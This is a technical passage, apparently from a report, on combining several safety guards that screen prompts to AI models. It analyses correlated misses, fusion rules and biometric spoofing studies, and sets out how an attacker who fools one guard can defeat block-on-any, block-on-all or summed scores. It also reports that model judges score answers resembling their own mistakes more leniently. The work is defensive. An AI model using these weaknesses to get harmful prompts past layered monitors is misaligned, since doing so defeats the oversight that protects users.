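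### Two guards that miss the same prompts

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two guards. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both guards miss exactly the same prompts. The share of harmful prompts that both miss is then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two language models that accept the same false claim. It involves no approximation, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. For two guards that each miss 10% of harmful prompts, it gives:

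| Correlation of misses | Missed by both (block-on-any) | Missed by at least one (block-on-all) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Under block-on-any, a second guard cuts misses tenfold if its errors are independent of the first guard's, but less than threefold if the correlation is 0.3. Under block-on-all, the same correlation reduces misses, because misses that the guards share count only once.

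Correlation matters more as guards get better. Two independent guards that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01%. At a correlation of 0.3 they jointly miss 0.31%, about 30 times as much, and nearly all of that comes from the correlation. When misses are rare, two equally good guards jointly miss roughly ρ times what one of them misses.

Two guards' individual miss rates also limit how many misses they can share. Their joint miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that both miss, cannot exceed the miss rate of the better guard. If one guard misses 10% and the other 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% under independence and at most 5%. The correlation at that upper limit is only 0.69, because guards with unequal miss rates cannot miss exactly the same prompts. A moderate correlation between unequal guards can therefore mean that the weaker guard catches almost nothing that the better one misses.

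The formula also applies to false blocks. Under block-on-any, two guards that each block 5% of benign prompts together block 9.75% if they err independently. If their false blocks have a correlation of 0.5, they block 7.4%, because more of the false blocks fall on the same prompts. Correlation therefore reduces both the number of extra attacks the second guard catches and the number of extra benign prompts it blocks.

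### How many independent guards an average is worth

Averaging scores helps because independent errors partly cancel, and shared errors do not. Suppose n guards have equally spread scores and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is that of one guard multiplied by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, report the same factor from earlier work on averaging classifiers' probability estimates, where it multiplies the error above the unavoidable minimum. The factor's reciprocal is the effective number of guards, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This measure comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026) applies it to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

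Ten guards with a correlation ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent guards. Adding more guards can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The effect on detection is large. The table uses guards with a d′ of 2, averages their scores, and sets the threshold to block 1% of benign prompts. It assumes bell curves with the same correlation for harmful and benign prompts:

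| Guards averaged | Misses if independent | Misses at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 36% |
| No limit | 0% | 31% |

An unlimited number of such guards would perform no better than two independent ones. After the first few, a developer would gain more from adding one guard that makes different errors than from another similar one.

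### Uneven difficulty is enough to create correlation

Guards that share no code or training data can still miss the same prompts if some prompts are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for redundant software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The usual calculation assumed that the versions would fail independently.

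Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

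Suppose each guard has a 2% chance of missing any prompt in one half of the harmful prompts and a 38% chance in the other half, so it misses 20% overall. Even if two guards err independently on each prompt, their errors have a correlation of 0.2 across all harmful prompts, and both guards miss (0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 = 7.2% of them instead of the 4% expected with no correlation. The relative gap grows with the number of guards. Five guards would all miss 0.4% of harmful prompts, about 12 times the 0.03% expected under independence.

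A measured correlation therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If a tester used only the hard half, the correlation would be zero, yet two guards would both miss 14.4% of the prompts. Attackers have good reason to send only hard prompts, so a low correlation is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they used hypothetical distributions. In one, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, at most a tenth of programs fail on any other input, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote of five versions then fails about 100 times less often than one version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

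Adding program versions can make majority voting less accurate. If 60% of programs fail on some group of inputs, a larger panel is more likely to have a failing majority on those inputs. Under block-on-any, adding a guard cannot increase misses, because any prompt the other guards block stays blocked.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one guard misses 2% of the first half of the prompts and 38% of the second, and another guard does the reverse, they jointly miss 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.76%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A guard that often misses reworded prompts and one that often misses encoded text might complement each other in this way.

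Fixing known failures can reduce such differences. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Guard developers face a similar trade-off when they retrain every guard on the same past attacks. Each guard improves, but the attacks they still miss are increasingly ones that none of them has seen.

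### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

With three or more guards, knowing how every pair behaves does not determine how the ensemble behaves. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, shows how much the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the voters' errors overlap. Three voters that are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% accuracy if their errors are independent, but can reach anything from 40% to 90% if they are not.

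The limits follow from counting votes. If three voters are each right on six of ten items, they cast 18 correct votes. A correct majority takes two correct votes, so at best the majority is right on nine items. At worst, all three voters are right on the same four items, which uses 12 of the correct votes. The other six are spread one each over the remaining six items, and the majority is wrong on all of them.

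Kuncheva and colleagues listed all 28 possible ways of distributing the errors over ten items. Three of them, restated for guards that each flag six of ten harmful prompts, have identical correlations of 0.17 between every pair:

| Flagged by all three | Flagged by two | Flagged by one | Flagged by none | Majority vote misses | Block-on-any misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
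| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The arrangement that is best for block-on-any is the worst for majority voting, and no pairwise statistic can distinguish it from the others. A developer who wants to know how often all the guards miss together has to count those cases directly.

In 12 of the 28 arrangements, the vote did better than independent voters would. Most of these had negatively related pairs, but in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems.

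Kuncheva and Whitaker then tested whether ten measures of diversity can predict which ensembles will do well. The measures included the correlation of errors, the rate of disagreement and the "double fault" (the share of items that both members of a pair get wrong). In simulated ensembles where all pairs were about equally dependent, every measure predicted the gain from voting, with rank correlations of at least 0.94.

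The relationship was much weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours, giving each member a different subset of ten measurements. The rank correlation between diversity and the gain from majority voting was between 0.17 and 0.38, depending on the measure. This may be partly because the gains were small. The average relationship was also weak in further tests with two other datasets.

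The double fault was the measure most closely tied to accuracy in four of the six set-ups in those further tests. It is also the pairwise measure closest to a plain count of failures. But a developer who has labelled prompts can measure the ensemble's miss and false-block rates directly, and then has little use for a diversity score.

### Fusion rules that allow for correlation

The Chair–Varshney rule multiplies the evidence from each verdict as if the verdicts were independent. Drakopoulos and Lee (1991), in *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, looked for the best rule without assuming independence. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* gives such a rule in terms of correlation coefficients. The rule reduces to the Chair–Varshney rule when all the coefficients are zero.

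For two guards, the correction takes the probability that each pair of verdicts would have under independence and multiplies it by 1 + ρz₁z₂. Each z is a guard's verdict (1 for a flag, 0 for silence) minus its flag rate, divided by the standard deviation of its verdicts. The designer calculates the corrected probability separately for harmful and benign prompts, then takes the likelihood ratio.

The guards from the Chair–Varshney example show what changes. Guard A flags 90% of harmful and 1% of benign requests, and guard B flags 60% and 5%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 within each class, the likelihood ratios become:

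| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,080 | 83 |
| Only A flags | 38 | 105 |
| Only B flags | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| Neither flags | 0.043 | 0.089 |

Flags from both guards are now slightly weaker evidence of harm than a flag from A alone, because B also flags 65% of the harmful requests that A flags but 70% of the benign ones. A system that multiplied the two flags' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence 13-fold.

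The correlations are hard to estimate. The full rule needs one coefficient for every pair of guards, every triple, and so on up to the whole ensemble, which comes to 26 per class for five guards and 1,013 for ten. Ordinary traffic reveals the coefficients for false blocks but not for misses, as with the guards' error rates.

A simpler approach is to choose whichever of the usual rules suits the correlation and tune the thresholds for it. *Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Correlated Biometric Classifiers* considers both finding the best rule for fixed thresholds and searching for the rule and thresholds together. *Role of Statistical Dependence Between Classifier Scores* (Venkataramani and Kumar, 2006) examines how dependence between biometric classifier scores determines which decision rule is best.

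Both the sign of the correlation and the class in which it occurs matter. The table takes the two guards with a d′ of 3 from the score-fusion example, again re-tuned so that each rule blocks 1% of benign prompts, and gives the share of harmful prompts missed:

| Correlation between the guards' scores | Block-on-any | Block-on-all | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| −0.5 for harmful prompts only | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
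| +0.5 for harmful prompts only | 18% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| +0.5 for benign prompts only | 11% | 19% | 8.2% |
| +0.5 for both | 18% | 17% | 13% |

Block-on-any works best when the guards miss different prompts, and block-on-all works best when they raise false alarms on different prompts. Block-on-any corresponds to the biometric AND rule, for which the ideal pair of classifiers would have negatively correlated impostor scores and positively correlated genuine scores. *Conditionally Dependent Classifier Fusion Using AND Rule for Improved Biometric Verification* (Venkataramani and Kumar, 2005) sets out to use such dependence instead of avoiding it.

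The last row is probably the most realistic for guards that read the same text. The two decision rules are nearly tied there, and the sum is still clearly better than either, though it has lost much of its advantage. The sum still halves a single guard's 25% miss rate.

Correlated false blocks help block-on-any very little at these thresholds. When each guard flags only 1 benign prompt in 200, a correlation of 0.5 between the guards' scores on benign prompts becomes a correlation of about 0.1 between their flags, because extreme scores coincide less often than moderate ones. The thresholds can therefore come down only slightly.

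### Shared errors among language models

Many guards are language models or are built from one, so the errors that language models share give some idea of how much guards' errors might overlap. The following studies used ordinary questions and claims, without trying to fool the models. The report later covers how much actual safeguards' errors overlap under attack.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed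 more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

These percentages have no direct counterpart for guards, because two wrong guards always agree when there are only two possible verdicts. But the percentages do suggest that models are often wrong for the same reasons, which would make their misses less likely to be independent.

Models' mistakes also seem to overlap more as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

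Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between scores and similarity averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the judged models. An output guard built from a model closely related to the one it protects might be too lenient for the same reason.

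Kohli measured how much a panel of judges gains from having more members. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

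The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the same judges erred independently, the panel was right on about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

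People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a test where judges chose the better of two responses and the right answers were clear, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

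Weighting the judges' votes helped little either. Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, as the Chair–Varshney rule weights sensors by reliability, and gained 0.2 points on the main dataset. Across all four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Such weights correct for differences in quality between judges, but these judges were of similar quality and failed on the same items.

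#### Whether different suppliers help

Buying guards from different companies, a natural remedy for correlated errors, would have made little difference in Kohli's panel. Pairs of judges from the same family had error correlations only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar result with 15 open-weight models, which judged whether claims in five datasets were true. They read each model's verdict from its text output and from probes on its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs,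 so measuring a specific pair is far more informative than checking who made the models.

Part of the reason is that these probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims. At such error rates, about half of the shared errors come from the independent term of the joint formula, which diversity cannot reduce. The same fall in correlation would cut joint misses by about a sixth for two guards that each miss 20%, but by over a quarter for two that each miss 1%. Using different suppliers may therefore help developers with very accurate guards more than these results suggest.

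Probes shared fewer errors than text outputs. When both accepted the same number of claims, two models' text outputs jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, and their probes jointly accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of this gain came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. This doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that a probe and an external classifier complement each other, because Gorbett and colleagues paired probes only with probes and outputs only with outputs.

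Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, both must be wrong about the same one. A developer could adapt this by asking each guard two separate questions, whether a prompt is safe and whether it is harmful. Because the check finds only contradictions, it would miss the error if both guards consistently called a harmful prompt safe.

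#### When every model fails at once

The cases that matter most for block-on-any are those where every member of Kohli's panel was wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often such cases occur in a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, and whether pairwise correlations predict them. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%.

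The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and its confidence interval runs from 3% to 8%. A problem with a faulty answer key would also count as one that every model failed. Still, we would expect this excess if all the models fail a few problems for a reason that pairwise statistics do not capture. For guards, the equivalent might be a language or an encoding that none of them can read.

The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Chen first used 0.53, the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, but the model requires the correlation between the underlying continuous abilities, which was 0.78. The wrong figure gave a predicted rate of 0.16% and made the excess look more than ten times as large as it was.

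Chen shows that a router, vote or cascade that outputs one of its members' answers cannot be right when every member is wrong, so its error rate cannot fall below the all-wrong rate. The same limit applies when guards send only verdicts and a voting rule combines them, because a vote cannot stop a prompt that no guard flagged. Adding the guards' scores can catch such a prompt, as it did for the one in the score-fusion example that fell just short of both guards' thresholds.

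## What happens when one of several traits is spoofed

The shared errors described so far were accidental, but an impostor with a fake finger causes an error deliberately and chooses which detector will make it. Engineers long expected fused systems to resist such attacks because, as Ross argued in 2007, the impostor would have to fake every trait at once. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, points out that no theory or experiment supported this belief, which came mostly from fused systems making fewer ordinary errors than single-trait systems.

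### How researchers tested the belief

The usual false accept rate doesn't measure how well a fused system resists spoofing, because it counts only zero-effort impostors, who present their own finger and face. Researchers therefore use the spoof false accept rate, which is how often the system accepts an attempt that includes at least one fake trait. This rate depends on which traits the attacker fakes and how well. The false reject rate doesn't change under attack, because genuine users have no reason to present fakes.

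*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) examines what happens after an impostor has successfully spoofed one trait. *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009) gives detailed figures for a system that combines a face with a fingerprint. The researchers randomly paired faces and fingerprints from two public databases to create "virtual" people, then used 40 for tuning and 60 for testing, and repeated this ten times.

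The spoofing was simulated, without physical fakes. Each impostor presented their own fingerprint together with a genuine image of the victim's face, as if they had copied the face perfectly. With the threshold set to admit 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 43% of these attempts. It was the most accurate rule overall without an attack, but the attack harmed it more than any other rule. A weighted sum also became far less secure.

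Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, found that false accepts rose dramatically when an impostor spoofed either the face or the fingerprint. They argued that fusion might not add security because a system with more sensors has more places to attack, and an intruder may need to defeat only some of them. According to Akhtar, later experiments that added iris recognition again showed that one fake trait could be enough to fool the system.

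### Why one good fake can be enough

Suppose a system adds two match scores between 0 and 1 and accepts anyone whose total exceeds 1. An ordinary impostor might score 0.1 on the fingerprint and 0.2 on the face. If the impostor uses a fake finger that scores 0.9, the total rises to 1.1 and the system accepts them, although the face is still a poor match.

The likelihood ratio rule has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Suppose a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as likely for the genuine user as for an impostor, while the face score is 100 times as likely for an impostor. Multiplying the two ratios favours the genuine user by 100 to 1. This is correct for people who present their own fingers, because they almost never score so high on somebody else's account. But the designer estimated the impostor distribution only from such people, so a high score counts as near-proof of identity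 even when it comes from a latex copy of the user's finger.

An imperfect fake of one trait can be enough to get an impostor accepted. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues simulated such fakes using face and fingerprint scores that NIST had published for 517 people. They modelled the scores as bell curves and moved the impostors' fingerprint curve part of the way towards the genuine users' curve, changing both its mean and its spread. In one system, with the threshold set to admit 1% of ordinary impostors, moving the curve slightly more than 15% of the way let in over half of the impostors with simulated fakes.

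Such a small shift can do this much damage because the fingerprint matcher separates genuine users from impostors so well. If genuine scores averaged 20 standard deviations above impostors' scores, a shift of 15% of that distance would put a score three standard deviations above the impostor average, higher than almost any ordinary impostor reaches.

Fake faces raised the false accept rate more gradually than fake fingerprints did, although it still exceeded 10% in all four systems once the fakes were good enough. Genuine and impostor scores overlapped more for faces than for fingerprints, so an impostor with a fake face still had to get past the more accurate fingerprint matcher.

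### Real fakes compared with perfect copies

These simulations did not show how well actual fakes score. Akhtar tested fake fingerprints cast in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate from moulds that the victims had helped to make. The fake faces were photos of the victims, shown on a laptop screen or printed on paper. Some were taken under conditions similar to those of the system's own images, and others were personal photos like those an attacker might find online.

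The table gives results for a weighted sum whose weights Akhtar had tuned on ordinary data. The threshold is the one that admits 1% of ordinary impostors, and each row has a single fake trait:

| Fake trait | Real fakes accepted | Prediction for perfect copies |
|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 65% | 95% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 19% | 96% |
| On-screen photo similar to the system's own images | 2.2% | 2.7% |
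| Personal photo | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Assuming that a fake perfectly copies the real trait greatly overstates the danger from silicone fingers but is roughly right for good photos. A cast finger loses some of the points where ridges end or fork, whereas a photo on a screen preserves most of what a face matcher measures. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) confirmed with real fakes that spoofing one trait can defeat a fused system, and they found that the perfect-copy assumption can be too pessimistic. A designer who relies on that assumption may give up accuracy to guard against an attack that nobody can carry out.

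Faking the face as well as the fingerprint added little here. A latex finger combined with an on-screen photo was accepted 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the latex finger alone, because tuning had given the fingerprint so much weight that the face hardly mattered. A plain sum, which weights both matchers equally, accepted only 28% of the latex fingers at the corresponding threshold. However, it accepted 16% of the fake faces, and it rejected 17% of genuine users, whereas the tuned sum rejected 5% of them.

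When Akhtar faked both traits, using silicone and on-screen photos, the combined system still resisted better than either matcher did alone against its own fake. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (Shokouhi, 2011) reports a similar result from simulations, in which spoofing weakened fused systems considerably but generally left them more robust than single matchers.

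### Six standard rules against the same fakes

*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) compared the usual fusion rules on newer fakes. The fingerprints came from 500 fingers of 50 people, with copies in materials such as silicone, gelatin and Play-Doh. The faces came from videos of 50 other people, and the fakes were warped photos, photos with eye holes and videos shown on a mobile device. The researchers again paired faces with fingers at random to create virtual users. They tuned the rules on 40% of these users, tested them on the rest and averaged the results of 25 such runs.

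They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The table shows the percentage of impostors that each rule then accepted. In the last two columns the fakes are simulated, with scores modelled on the most effective earlier ones:

| Rule | Own finger and face | Fake finger | Fake face | Simulated strong fake finger | Simulated strong fake face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
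| Weighted sum | 0.0 | 25.8 | 13.2 | 33.7 | 42.0 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Support vector machine (learns a curved boundary) | 0.0 | 42.0 | 5.5 | 46.1 | 56.7 |

Five of the six rules look perfect when tested against ordinary impostors, but they let through between 23% and 42% of physical fake fingers. The results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Against fake fingers, the standard deviation was 14 percentage points for the sum rule and 26 for the minimum rule.

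The fake fingers and the fake faces moved the scores by similar amounts, about a third of the way from the impostor average to the genuine average. The fake fingers did more damage under every rule because they disabled the more accurate matcher, leaving the face matcher to catch the impostor. Simulations with fakes of widely varying quality generally gave the same result, except under the two sum rules.

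The quality of the fake can matter more than the accuracy of the matcher. In the last column, the simulated faces moved scores about 91% of the way to the genuine average, while the simulated fingers moved them only 40%. The faces did more damage under every rule. A similar difference may explain a result in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016), which added the scores of one face and four fingers. Faking only the face gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, compared with 1.2% for faking only one finger.

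The product rule did about as well as the sum rule against fake fingers and much better against fake faces. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. A very poor match on one trait can therefore keep an impostor out, so the veto that did so much harm in Kittler's digit experiment is useful here. To get this protection, a guard developer would multiply the guards' estimates that a prompt is *safe*. Multiplying their estimates of harm would instead give the veto to the guard the attacker has fooled.

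### Why the strictest-looking rule did worst

The minimum rule compares the lower of the two match scores with a threshold, so it accepts people only if both scores pass. It is the biometric AND, or block-on-any in guard terms. It was the easiest rule to defeat with a fake finger, although one might expect it to be the hardest to defeat with a single fake.

Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the limit on false rejects. Under the minimum rule, one poor reading is enough to reject a genuine user. To keep such rejections to 2%, the designer has to lower the threshold, which lets in more impostors, whether or not they use fakes.

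The rule also uses the same threshold for both matchers. This threshold must lie below nearly all the genuine scores from each matcher, so the matcher that gives genuine users lower scores determines it. The other matcher could otherwise use a much higher threshold without rejecting many genuine users.

### The two-guard example under attack

The score-fusion example had two equally good guards, with benign scores centred on 0 and harmful scores centred on 3, and thresholds that block 1% of benign prompts in total. Suppose an attacker finds a way to lower only guard 1's score. The table shows the share of harmful prompts missed when these scores fall to the benign average, and when they fall to −3, so that guard 1 finds the prompts far more innocent than ordinary ones:

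| Rule | No attack | Guard 1's scores centred on 0 | Guard 1's scores centred on −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-on-any | 11% | 33% | 34% |
| Block-on-all | 8.4% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Sum | 2.8% | 58% | 99% |

Under block-on-any, guard 2 can still block a prompt by itself. It misses somewhat more than the 25% a single guard would miss, because its threshold is 2.57 instead of 2.33. Lowering guard 1's score further barely helps the attacker. But under the sum rule, a score of −3 from guard 1 cancels a score of 3 from guard 2, and the total looks like that of a benign prompt.

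Block-on-any is the best of the three rules here, but it did worst against fake fingers in the experiment by Biggio and colleagues. Both comparisons hold the false-block rate (or false reject rate) fixed, so that can't explain the discrepancy, but three other differences probably do.

Which rule works better depends partly on the strength of the attack. The fake fingers moved scores only about a third of the way toward genuine scores on average, and a partial shift like this favours the sum. If the attacker lowers guard 1's average from 3 to 2, the sum misses 11% of attacks and block-on-any misses 24%. The sum still uses guard 1's weaker warning, while block-on-any ignores any score below its threshold. Block-on-any becomes the better rule only after guard 1's average has moved about two-thirds of the way to the benign average.

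The matchers in the experiment were also unequal and shared a threshold. To see the effect, suppose guard A has benign scores centred on 0 and harmful scores centred on 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Guard B is noisier, with centres of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The total false-block rate is again 1%, and fooling a guard means moving its scores to the benign average:

| Rule | Missed without attack | Missed when B is fooled | Missed when A is fooled |
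|---|---|---|---|
| Block-on-any, one shared threshold | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Block-on-any, separate thresholds (0.5% false blocks each) | 6.6% | 7.7% | 85% |
| Plain sum | 21% | 70% | 84% |
| Sum with likelihood ratio weights | 2.6% | 7.8% | 96% |

With a shared threshold, block-on-any performs much worse than the sum rule when there is no attack, and slightly worse when the attacker fools B. Guard B's noisy benign scores force the threshold up to 4.65, which is far too high for guard A. With separate thresholds, an attack on B barely degrades block-on-any. The failure of the minimum rule is therefore mainly a reason not to apply one threshold to detectors with different score distributions.

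No rule performs well when the attacker fools guard A, the better guard. The likelihood ratio weights are the best choice without an attack, but they do worst in this case because they rely mostly on guard A. This agrees with the experiment, in which the likelihood ratio rule was the best of the six against fake faces but accepted 38% of the fake fingers.

The shapes of the score distributions also differ. In the two-guard example, an attack shifts the whole bell curve. Fake fingerprints instead produced a long tail, with many scoring like a stranger's finger and some almost like the real one. The attack's success then depends on how many fakes in the tail pass the fingerprint threshold, and the minimum rule's lenient threshold lets more of them pass. Biggio and colleagues had also scaled the scores to run from about 0 to 1, so even an excellent fake could add only about one point to a sum,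 a limit that does not apply to the guard score of −3.

### Limiting how much one score can reassure

A developer can impose such a limit by capping scores. For guards, this means raising any harm score below a set floor to that floor. A fooled guard can then fail to warn, but it has only a limited ability to cancel another guard's warning.

For the two equal guards, with the threshold on the sum re-tuned each time to keep false blocks at 1%, the share of harmful prompts missed is:

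| Floor for each score | Threshold for the sum | No attack | Guard 1's scores centred on 0 | Guard 1's scores centred on −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 2.8% | 58% | 99% |
| 0 | 3.31 | 2.8% | 48% | 62% |
| 1 | 3.69 | 4.4% | 35% | 38% |
| 2.57 | 5.15 | 11% | 33% | 34% |

A floor at the benign average adds almost no misses when there is no attack, since harmful prompts rarely score below it, and it prevents the worst outcome. A floor of 1 raises ordinary misses from 2.8% to 4.4% and gives nearly as much protection as block-on-any. A floor of 2.57 makes the capped sum identical to block-on-any, because two scores at the floor add up to exactly the threshold and any higher score from either guard pushes the sum above it.

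The right floor depends on how likely the attack is. Raising the floor from 0 to 1 increases the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points on ordinary harmful prompts and reduces it by 24 points on attacks that centre guard 1's scores on −3. The higher floor therefore lowers the overall miss rate if more than about 1 in 16 harmful prompts uses such an attack. A floor is especially worth considering for developers who add logits, as Cunningham and colleagues do, because logits have no lower limit.

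Wild and colleagues tested a different way to limit one detector's influence, replacing the sum with the median. They used 85 virtual people, each with four fingers and one face, and replaced up to five of the samples with fakes. With the sum, the equal error rate rose from 0% without fakes to 2.3% with one fake and 12.2% with five. With the median, it was 0.42% without fakes, 0.87% with one and 1.2% with two. The median was therefore less accurate without fakes but more stable when fakes were added.

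These figures probably understate the damage in a working system. Computing an equal error rate means adjusting the threshold for each kind of attack, but in practice the operator has to set the threshold before knowing which fakes will arrive.

Wild and colleagues also tried a compromise, which finds the median, drops any score too far from it and averages the rest. A narrow limit makes this behave like the median and a wide one like the sum. The median and this compromise both treat the unusual score as the fake one. For guards, this is reasonable if an attack fools one or two out of five, but if it fools four, the unusual score is the only correct alarm, and the system discards it. A floor never discards an alarm, and it is also useful with only two guards, where the median is the same as the average and so gives no protection.

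### Asking for the second trait only when needed

All these systems work in parallel, examining every trait. A serial biometric system asks for the second trait only if the first leaves it undecided, so most genuine users need just one reading. In *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks* (2012), Roli, Fumera and Marcialis tested both arrangements with real rather than simulated spoofs of faces and fingerprints. Spoofing one trait could defeat either arrangement, but the serial one could offer a favourable balance of accuracy, speed and robustness.

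In a serial system, the damage depends on which detector the attacker can fool. Suppose guard 1 in the example comes first. It clears prompts that score below 1, blocks those above 3 and sends the rest to guard 2. If the attacker lowers guard 1's scores to the benign average, guard 1 clears 84% of harmful prompts without sending them to guard 2. If the attacker fools only guard 2, guard 1 still blocks half of the harmful prompts, so at most half get through.

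For security, the guard that is hardest to fool should come first, or the first guard should at least clear a prompt only when its score is very low. This can conflict with the usual practice of putting the guard that needs the least computation first. A fingerprint terminal can choose at random which trait to request first. A developer could similarly randomize the order of the guards, but the slower ones would then run on more of the traffic.

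### One prompt reaches every guard

The biometric results depend on Biggio and colleagues' assumption that a fake affects only the matcher for the trait it imitates. This is a natural assumption for biometrics, since a latex finger doesn't change the impostor's face or the score the face matcher gives it. It is doubtful for text, because a rewritten prompt goes to every guard that reads the input and may change all their scores at once.

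This can reverse the ranking of the rules. The next table uses the two equal guards again and compares attacks that lower one score with attacks that lower both:

| Average scores of harmful prompts | Block-on-any misses | Block-on-all misses | Sum misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (no attack) | 11% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 33% | 90% | 58% |
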